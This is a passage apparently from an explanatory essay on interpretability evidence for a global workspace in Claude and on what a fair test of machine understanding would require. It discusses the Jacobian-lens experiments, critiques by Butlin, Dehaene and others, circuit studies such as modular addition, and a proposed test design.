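To test selectivity, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages, including one in Spanish, without stating the language. While the model processed a question about the Spanish passage, they changed the "Spanish" pattern to "French". The model then identified the language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

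The results were much the same across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so only the change showed whether the model was using it.

In a second experiment, information about line length was missing from the J-space until the task required it. Language models track how many characters a line contains, which helps them decide where to break it. When the model simply continued a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. These results make it less likely that the earlier swap was just too weak to overcome the model's long practice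 at continuing text.

The researchers then removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten most active patterns at each token, across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was likely to say next so that it could still speak. With the heaviest removal, the model got almost no two-step questions right. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But it was about as good as before at multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. It did much better at mathematical problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in the J-space.

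With the Spanish passage, removing the patterns changed the naming of the language but not the fluent continuation. Naming a language is surely no harder than writing fluently in it, so this result is evidence against the idea that removing the patterns just harms difficult tasks most.

A more serious problem is deciding which tasks are automatic. Translation suffered badly, though it may seem automatic for a model that has read so much text in many languages. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the results do not always match intuition, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needs the J-space. To test the claim, someone would have to decide which tasks are automatic before seeing the results.

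### Were the patterns bound to be influential?

In global workspace theory, information in the workspace reaches many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how strongly parts of the network respond to J-space patterns. In the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplified these patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones.

Butlin and colleagues doubt that this is good evidence for a workspace, because we should expect the lens to find patterns with large effects inside the network. This is a concrete case of the circularity objection, since the researchers searched for patterns that influence the network's output and then counted that influence as a discovery.

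Gurnee and colleagues also tested patterns they had found with sparse autoencoders, which do not select for words. Again, the network most amplified the patterns that were most similar to the J-space. But the researchers used the lens to decide which patterns were most similar, so this result only partly addresses the worry.

Another method, the "tuned lens", is trained to predict a model's output from its middle layers. It predicted the next word better than the Jacobian lens at every depth, but it was worse at revealing intermediate steps such as "spider", and swapping the patterns it found changed fewer of the model's answers. So a close connection to the model's output is not enough to explain the results on reasoning.

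Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that a model has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream. They might not form one if, for example, some were available because they helped with arithmetic, others were available because they helped with stories, and separate mechanisms handled each group. Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a unified stream is suggestive but incomplete. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in the original theory, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has such modules.

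### What the theory's authors found missing

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They see parallels to the human workspace in the J-space's limited capacity, wide connections and flexible use, and in the division between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing. They also count its readiness for report as a parallel, though the lens guaranteed that the J-space would have this property. They have a stake in the result, because the study supports a theory they helped develop. But they also pointed out missing evidence, and Anthropic's researchers added some experiments partly in response.

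The researchers first tested for ignition. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and, in place of a country's name, gave the model a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they closely matched one country or the other, and a small change in the blend could switch which one they matched.

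The researchers first measured this effect without the lens, so it does not depend on how they chose the J-space. It closely matches one part of ignition, in which the system settles on one interpretation. But the experiment varied which country the input favoured, not how faint the input was, so it does not show that a weak signal either enters the workspace fully or stays out, as happens when people look at faint pictures. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing that with images of gradually increasing contrast.

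Capacity was another difficulty, because about 25 J-space patterns are active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. However, several patterns may belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the lens soon showed almost all the animals on the list, including ones the model had not reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. Counting ideas instead of patterns brings the figure closer to the human one, but the comparison depends on how researchers decide what counts as one idea. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens may miss some ideas completely.

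The third difference is harder to explain away. Signals in the brain travel round loops, which keep a thought active for as long as it is needed, while Claude processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache reply that successive layers can partly substitute for successive trips round a loop, and that a model also takes its own earlier output as input. If so, a system needs enough processing steps, but they don't have to form loops.

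This version of the requirement risks including too much, as do the more general descriptions that replaced "six layers" in the study of bird brains. Almost any modern neural network has many successive layers, so this version excludes very little, and the other requirements have to rule out more systems.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggest giving Claude versions of tests that researchers already use on people and animals:

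- **Patterns within patterns.** A person hears the same sequence many times, for example four identical tones followed by a different one. A fifth identical tone then breaks the overall pattern, although it continues the immediate run. The brain reacts to changes in the immediate run even during sleep or coma, but detecting a break in the overall pattern seems to require consciousness.
- **Linking events across a gap.** People can learn to associate two overlapping events without being aware of the connection, but apparently not when a second or two separates them. A version for Claude uses lists in which the first word determines the last, so that "river" always ends a list that starts with "violin". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were next to each other.
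- **Avoiding the obvious answer.** The researchers gave the model a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and told it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often.
- **Noticing mistakes.** People can often tell that they have made an error before anyone points it out. When the researchers told the model not to think about something, the lens often showed "damn" and words connected with failure.

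The third test is impressive because removing the pattern made it harder for the model to avoid the word "France" but barely affected its ability to say it. If the pattern only made the model more likely to say the word, removing it should have made the word easier to avoid.

The fourth is much weaker. The model failed to suppress the thought in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the instruction, rather than the failure, may have called up the words.

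### Other models and other tests

If a workspace is a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking, it should appear in models from other companies. Nanda and two junior researchers tried the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results. Swapping patterns changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly. They had moderate success with deliberate control and reproduced the finding that a model answering in one language may use patterns for words in another. The experiments with poems and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was less capable or because the researchers had made a mistake.

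The experiments with two-step questions seemed to work at first. But changing the answer directly was always more effective than changing the intermediate step, so the "Frenchness" explanation may be correct for that model and those questions. Nanda still thinks the original study makes an overwhelming case that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, which he had already suspected. He offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

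In August 2026 a different approach to ignition appeared. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, did not use the Jacobian lens. He trained probes to read information such as grammatical correctness from every layer of 12 fairly small models, and then fitted a curve to their accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy at layer } \ell = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

Accuracy rises from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$, and $\ell_0$ is the layer where it is halfway between them. The ignition index is $\beta$, which is larger when the rise is more abrupt. It averaged 130.0 in ordinary language models and 68.7 in two Mamba models. Mamba models lack attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw directly on any earlier token. The index was far lower when the labels were randomly shuffled, so it does reflect information in the network.

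It is much less clear that the index measures ignition. In the brain, ignition is a sudden change as a stimulus gets stronger, while the index measures a sudden change from one layer to another. A network could make information readable within a few layers and still respond gradually as the input gets stronger. Rahbar predicted that stronger inputs would produce steeper curves, but they did not consistently do so. By his own count, three of his four predictions were not confirmed as stated. Almost a quarter of the fitted curves also reached the highest value he allowed, often when the input was so degraded that the probes were close to guessing.

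In November 2026, He and Wu studied what a model does with the information in a workspace. Their test swaps in a message from another story to show whether the receiving part of the model ignores the message, repeats an answer it contains, or combines it with information of its own. They found all three among models with built-in workspaces. Two of the models differed only in their training data. Both answered almost every question correctly and failed without the workspace, but one repeated answers and the other combined information. In another design, the modules hardly used the workspace. Checking only whether a system has a workspace would not distinguish these models.

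He and Wu also tried their method on a small ready-made model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in a task where the model had to look up the code for a name it had just produced. When they swapped in the representation of a different name, the number of answers that gave the new name's code in the original table rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

They did not test the J-space, though they describe representations of that kind as the natural next target. A suitable experiment might pair the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs with one about the wings of the insect that makes honey. Researchers would record the J-space contents while a model answered the second question, then substitute them for its J-space contents while it answered the first. The answer should be 8 if the substitution has no effect, 4 if the model repeats the number of wings, and 6 if it takes the bee from the substituted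 contents and works out how many legs a bee has. This would test contents the model produced itself, unlike the change from "spider" to "ant".

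## What would a fair test of understanding in an AI system require?

Swapping part of a model's inner state can show how the model uses that part, but someone still has to decide whether using it that way counts as understanding. Many researchers avoid this decision by giving the machine a task that psychologists use to test whether a child understands something.

Grzankowski thinks it is a mistake to interpret a language model's success on a psychological test as we would a child's. In a typical test, a child has to say where a person will look for cookies that somebody else moved while that person was out of the room. If the child answers correctly, psychologists conclude that she can reason about what other people believe, much as adults do. The known resemblance between children and adults supports this conclusion, but language models aren't known to resemble adults in that way. A model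 has also learnt from a large part of the internet, which probably includes descriptions of the test.

Grzankowski accepts that a machine could be intelligent in a way alien to us. If so, he says, researchers need a test for alien intelligence, or for intelligence in general, and they can't assume that a test for children will work. He recommends looking at how the machine gets its answers.

### A bottle of milk

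His main example is GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 117 million weights. Given a sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the shops" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", it adds "Mary". In 2022, researchers led by Kevin Wang traced this answer to a circuit, a group of components that together do one job. The circuit works roughly like this:

1. Find all the names so far, which are John, Mary and John.
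2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. One group detects that a name has occurred before. A second group stops a third from attending to that name, so the third group copies the remaining name.

Grzankowski is sure that completing the sentence by removing repeated names does not show linguistic competence, although he doesn't define competence. He describes one competent way to do it, in which a reader notices that only John and Mary are around and that John is doing the giving, and remembers that people don't usually give things to themselves. He allows that there may be other competent ways.

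He rules something out without a full theory, as Block did with the string-searching machine, so he needs a reason to be sure. He says the procedure looks more like mechanical pattern matching than thinking. That is a weak reason, because almost any process looks mechanical if described in small enough steps. A better reason is that the procedure doesn't use the verb. For example, in the sentence "After John and Mary went to the shops, the cashier found John's wallet and gave it back to", the names are again John, Mary and John, so the rule gives "Mary", but anyone who understands the sentence will say "John".

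This standard is fair to unfamiliar minds because it comes from the English language rather than the human brain. Whoever understands "gave" has to respond to who gives and who receives, but a Martian or a neural network may do that in any way. Grzankowski doesn't require them to use the reasoning he attributes to his competent reader, and it would be unfair to do so.

His verdict also applies only to the procedure. GPT-2 Small might have other circuits that deal with the cashier, and a woman rushing through a grammar quiz might pick the unrepeated name even though she knows English.

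Grzankowski also has a more general standard in mind. He borrows a story from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a clever octopus. Two people on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The octopus doesn't seem to understand English, and Bender and Koller suggest this is because it probably doesn't realise that the signals have meanings.

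Grzankowski points out that this explanation is nearly circular, since it makes understanding a condition of itself. He requires only that a system handle its symbols at least partly because of what they mean. Dretske's account of representation helps to explain this requirement. By that standard, he thinks Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board may be a real spark of intelligence, even if the network is not an intelligent player.

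### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose a more detailed standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then describe three tiers of understanding and collect evidence for each from inside neural networks.

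The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern also responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, so it did not simply represent bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

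The last result matters because Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also produce readable features in random networks. A feature that changes what the model writes does more than match a description. But this crude intervention shows only that the pattern makes the model talk about the bridge. Someone who has the concept can also draw the right conclusions from it, such as how to get from San Francisco to the other side of the strait.

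The second tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. In the simplest picture, one part of a network becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a strong weight connects it to another part that stands for being in San Francisco. Real networks spread such a fact over many weights, but researchers have used interventions to find the layers that supply most of this information. This tier also includes tracking a situation as it changes, for which the main evidence is Othello-GPT.

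At the third tier, principled understanding, a model learns a rule that covers many separate facts. A child who has memorised that 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 3 = 7 knows two facts, but one who can add can also work out sums she has never seen. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example is a small network that learnt to add on a circle.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a circle, such as a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Mathematicians write this as $9 + 5 \equiv 2 \pmod{12}$ and call 12 the modulus.

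Neel Nanda, who later worked on Othello-GPT, and other researchers trained a network on sums of this kind with a modulus of 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. They gave it some of the sums with their answers, but no rules. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a table of memorised answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent.

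The researchers found that the network had learnt to turn each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

The network has no clock hands to turn, but it can describe each angle by two numbers, its cosine and its sine. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are about −0.87 and 0.5. It then combines them by the rules that students learn in trigonometry:

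$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = (0)(-0.87) - (-1)(0.5) = 0.5,$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b = (-1)(-0.87) + (0)(0.5) = 0.87.$$

The angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network never has to check whether the total has passed 12, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles where the numbers go round two, three or more times as fast, and adds up the scores. With three such circles on a 12-hour clock, some of the scores are:

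| Candidate answer | Normal speed | Twice as fast | Three times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The faster circles separate 2 from 3 more clearly, but some wrong answers also get the top score on each one. Only the right answer scores well on every circle. The real network used five speeds.

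The researchers checked that the network relied on this method by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. They switched off the circuit to see how well the memorised answers did alone, then everything else to see how well the circuit did. The circuit had formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came when the network shed its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, so keeping both the circuit and the memorised answers increased the penalty.

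This is about as good as evidence from inside a network gets, and it shows that the network is not looking up its answers. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so, because it brings many facts under one true principle and extends to new cases. But an ordinary clock also adds hours by turning through angles, works for every sum and contains no table of answers, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. The network differs from the clock in having learned its method rather than being given it by a designer. Anyone who thinks this is why the network understands and the clock doesn't is relying on a condition about a system's history, and should say so before examining its circuits.

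People may agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in performing well will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who thinks it consists in having the right inner structure will prefer EQUATION. For the second scientist, a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding.

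The first scientist can still change her mind without looking inside LOOK-UP, if she asks it for a time that isn't in its table. The second scientist has to say which inner structures count. He also has to show that the system uses them because, as Chen and colleagues point out, we would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law if she regularly misapplies it, even if her brain contains it.

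### Several methods for one sum

Researchers often find that larger models use several methods on the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates that the total is around 92. Another part works out that the total must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does, and a third works out that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce 95. Similarly, when a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while his name makes basketball in particular more likely.

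Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. Some members only recite passages from the training data. Merullo and colleagues partly separated these members from the rest by identifying and removing the weights that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

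A system that uses several methods can still understand a problem if they all track something true about it. An accountant who estimates a total before adding up the column still understands addition. What happens when the methods disagree matters more. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other circuits that responded to the argument's subject matter could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that included the claim that apples are institutions than one that included the claim that apples are fruits.

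People make this mistake too, and psychologists call it belief bias. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when they are using a shortcut and override it, and that people try to explain many things by a few principles. They think we should trust a model less if it can't do these things, even if it contains a circuit that understands. This is a good argument about trust, but the standard is too high for understanding, because a small child can understand what it is to give someone a toy long before she can monitor her own reasoning.

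Finding a good mechanism in a model supports only a limited claim, for example that the model follows the form of an argument when the subject is familiar. To claim more, researchers have to find out how often that mechanism determines the answer.

### Evidence about process

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) argues that AI researchers are repeating a mistake psychologists made for about half a century. Behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence, so they could not explain how people get from a question to an answer. Konigsberg thinks that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions companies use to compare their models, have the same limitation. A benchmark records a model's answer but not how the model produced it. The model might have worked out the answer or only remembered it, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark does not necessarily show reasoning.

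His own examples suggest that a test of inputs and outputs can get round this, though he says that none can. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. People took about a second longer for every additional 60 degrees of difference between the views, as if they were rotating the object in their minds. Shepard and Metzler learned something about an inner process by measuring response times, without examining anyone's brain.

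Konigsberg's main evidence about language models is also behavioural. In 2023, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. We can't infer from this result how current models would do. The method is still useful, because a system that understands the problem should ignore the extra sentence, while one that is matching it to similar problems may not.

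Konigsberg shows that a single score can't identify the process behind it. A series of well-chosen tests can rule out many members of $M(o)$, as Pfungst's tests did with Clever Hans. Evidence from inside a system can then help separate those that remain, or suggest a question on which their answers would differ.

Konigsberg also sees a difficulty that psychologists didn't have. They knew that people had mental processes and disagreed only about whether science could study them. With AI, he says, nobody knows whether the computations inside a network amount to reasoning, and researchers still need frameworks for deciding which ones do. This is a large gap in a proposal to judge systems by their processes. He does ask anyone who says a system reasons to specify what findings would refute the claim, but they need an idea of what reasoning is before they can do that.

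### Who sets the standard, and when?

Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when a critic objects to how a machine produced an answer rather than to the answer itself. One such objection may be fair, but a critic who raises a new one after every success may be impossible to satisfy.

He imagines a present-day language model arriving on an alien space probe, with the same abilities and inner workings but no record of how it was made. He expects many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now. How a system came about is evidence, he says, but it should count for less as we learn more about what the system does and how it works. He wants behaviour and mechanism to count together, and evidence about mechanism to be able to raise our estimate of a system's intelligence as well as lower it.

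Gilestro said a sceptic's criterion must be testable, apply equally to humans and animals, and be fixed before the sceptic sees the evidence. Grzankowski's verdict on GPT-2 Small does well on the first two conditions. Researchers can check whether a circuit removes repeated names, and he could judge a person who used that trick the same way. But he rejected the procedure only after Wang's group had found it. The sentence about the cashier is a good independent reason to agree with him, but his method would still have let him find some other fault in a more sophisticated circuit.

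Those who think that models understand have the same problem. Beckmann and Queloz took their general idea of understanding from earlier philosophers, but they designed their three tiers to organise discoveries that researchers had already made. The circuit for modular addition helped to inspire the tiers, so it was almost certain to pass a test based on them.

Criteria fixed in advance may exclude a valid method that nobody anticipated. Suppose the researchers had first listed the methods that would count as knowing how to add modulo 113. They would probably have included adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They might easily have left out the network's method, which turns numbers into angles on five circles at once, and the network would then have failed. But if researchers can add a method to the list whenever it impresses them, no network can fail.

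They can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing what a structure must do and leaving open how it does it. Before looking inside the network, they could have required that:

- the structure gives correct answers to sums that were not in the training data;
- it does so without storing an answer for each sum;
- switching it off spoils those answers; and
- changing an intermediate result changes the final answer by a predictable amount.

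The circles could meet all four conditions, although none of the conditions mentions circles. Functionalists similarly describe the role of a mental state and leave science to discover what fills that role.

The description of the job still contains a theory that may be wrong. A network might also do the job in a way so unfamiliar that nobody recognises it. If researchers find nothing that meets their conditions in a system that performs well, they should leave the verdict open rather than record a failure. If they learn from one model that their conditions were too narrow, they should apply the new conditions to a model they haven't examined yet. Similarly, they already train probes on one set of recordings and test them on another.

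### Right once or right every time

Behaviour is more informative when researchers ask the same thing more than once. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single attempt. The researchers then write five versions of each question, and the model passes a question only if it gets all five right. (These numbers are invented.)

The result depends on why the model makes mistakes. If it always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, it will pass the other 97 per cent however often anyone asks. But if it has a 3 per cent chance of slipping on every answer, it will pass only

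$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86,$$

or 86 per cent. A fall of this size could therefore come from rare slips on almost any question, without there being any question that the model fails to understand.

The pattern of mistakes helps separate these possibilities. If a model makes mistakes about equally often on every version, it is unreliable in the way a tired person is. If it goes wrong whenever the names change, it was probably relying on the names. People should take the repeated test too, since they also slip on easy questions and it would be unfair to expect perfect consistency only from machines.

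A fair test has to check that the system has taken in the question before anyone draws conclusions from its answer. If a model misreads a picture, its answer shows very little about whether it can reason about what the picture contains. Gilestro makes a similar point about early language models that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They received words in chunks of several letters, so they had no direct access to the individual letters.

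### A test for one skill

Researchers could combine these requirements in a test of one small ability, such as tracking who has an object as it changes hands. The test below is an illustration that nobody has run in this form.

**1. A fair test needs an exact claim.** Chen and colleagues recommend naming the system and the thing it is supposed to understand. Here the system is one version of a language model, without a search engine or other tools. If it passes, the researchers will say only that it understands changes of possession in short English stories, not that it understands English.

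**2. State the theory.** Someone who understands that Ann gave Ben the key knows that Ben now has it and Ann doesn't. That person knows this whether the story says that Ann gave it, Ben took it or Ann sold it to him, and can use it to answer different questions. This theory of understanding is based on what the words mean, not on how brains work, so a machine can satisfy it without working like a brain.

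**3. Sort the structures before looking.** The researchers write down what they might find and how they would judge it:

| Possible finding | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A record of who has the key, which changes when the key does and which many kinds of question use | Counts | It does what the theory describes |
| A rule that picks the last name or the unrepeated name | Does not count | It ignores whether the key changed hands |
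| Stored answers to particular stories | Does not count | It cannot deal with a new story |
| No lasting record, but a calculation that goes through the whole story again for each question | Undecided | It may respect every change without storing the result |
| Separate methods for "gave", "sold" and "took" | Undecided | They may or may not agree in new cases |

**4. The test should use stories on which the shortcuts fail.** For example: "Ann has a key. Ann gives it to Ben, and Ben shows it to Cara. Who can open the door?" The answer is Ben, because he showed Cara the key but didn't give it to her. A system that picks the last name, or the only name that isn't repeated, will answer Cara.

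In other stories, the researchers use an invented verb. They explain that to "blick" something to a person is to give it to them permanently, then ask who has the key after Ann blicks it to Ben. They repeat each story several times, with different names and in a different order. People answer questions about the same stories, and the researchers use their results to decide how many mistakes to allow.

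**5. The researchers set up controls.** They train probes to predict who has the key from the model's activations, and test them on new stories. They do the same with an untrained copy of the model, and with arbitrary labels instead of the correct ones. They also build two small programs, one that keeps a record of who has the key and one that picks the last name mentioned. If their methods can't distinguish these programs, the researchers aren't ready to use those methods on the model.

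**6. Change the record.** Suppose the probes find what looks like a record that Ben has the key. The researchers replace it with the corresponding pattern from a story in which Cara has it. If they have found the right thing, the answers should change as follows:

- Who can open the door? The answer changes from Ben to Cara.
- Whom should Ann ask if she needs the key? It changes from Ben to Cara.
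- To whom did Ann give the key? It is still Ben, because the change affects who has the key now and not what happened earlier.
- Who has the umbrella? It stays the same.

If all four answers change to Cara, the researchers have probably found a pattern that only makes the model more likely to write "Cara". They also replace the record with a random pattern of the same size, which should not produce this set of answers.

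**7. Decide by a rule written beforehand.** The rule includes the number of correct answers and successful replacements that the researchers will require, which they can base on the results for people and for the two programs. It covers four outcomes:

- If the model answers consistently and has a structure that counts, the result supports the claim.
- If it answers well and the researchers find only a shortcut, they check whether the shortcut explains its answers to the stories in step 4. If it doesn't, some other method must be at work and they have to keep looking.
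- If it answers well and they find only an undecided structure, or none, the verdict on its inner process stays open. They can still report what it is able to do.
- If it answers badly, the result counts against the claim, unless its mistakes come from something irrelevant, such as trouble with unusual names.

**8. The list changes only for the next test.** If the researchers find a structure that nobody thought of, they describe what it does. They use that description to predict which new stories the model will get right and wrong, and how its answers will change when they alter the structure. If the predictions come true and the structure follows the key correctly, they add it to the list of structures that count. They still use the old list to judge the model where they found the structure, and apply the new list to models they haven't yet examined.

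The researchers must also revise the list if studies of people give them reason to. Suppose psychologists discovered that people who easily follow these stories keep no record of who has the key, and instead go back over the story each time someone asks. The researchers would then have to move that method from "undecided" to "counts", for machines as well as for people.
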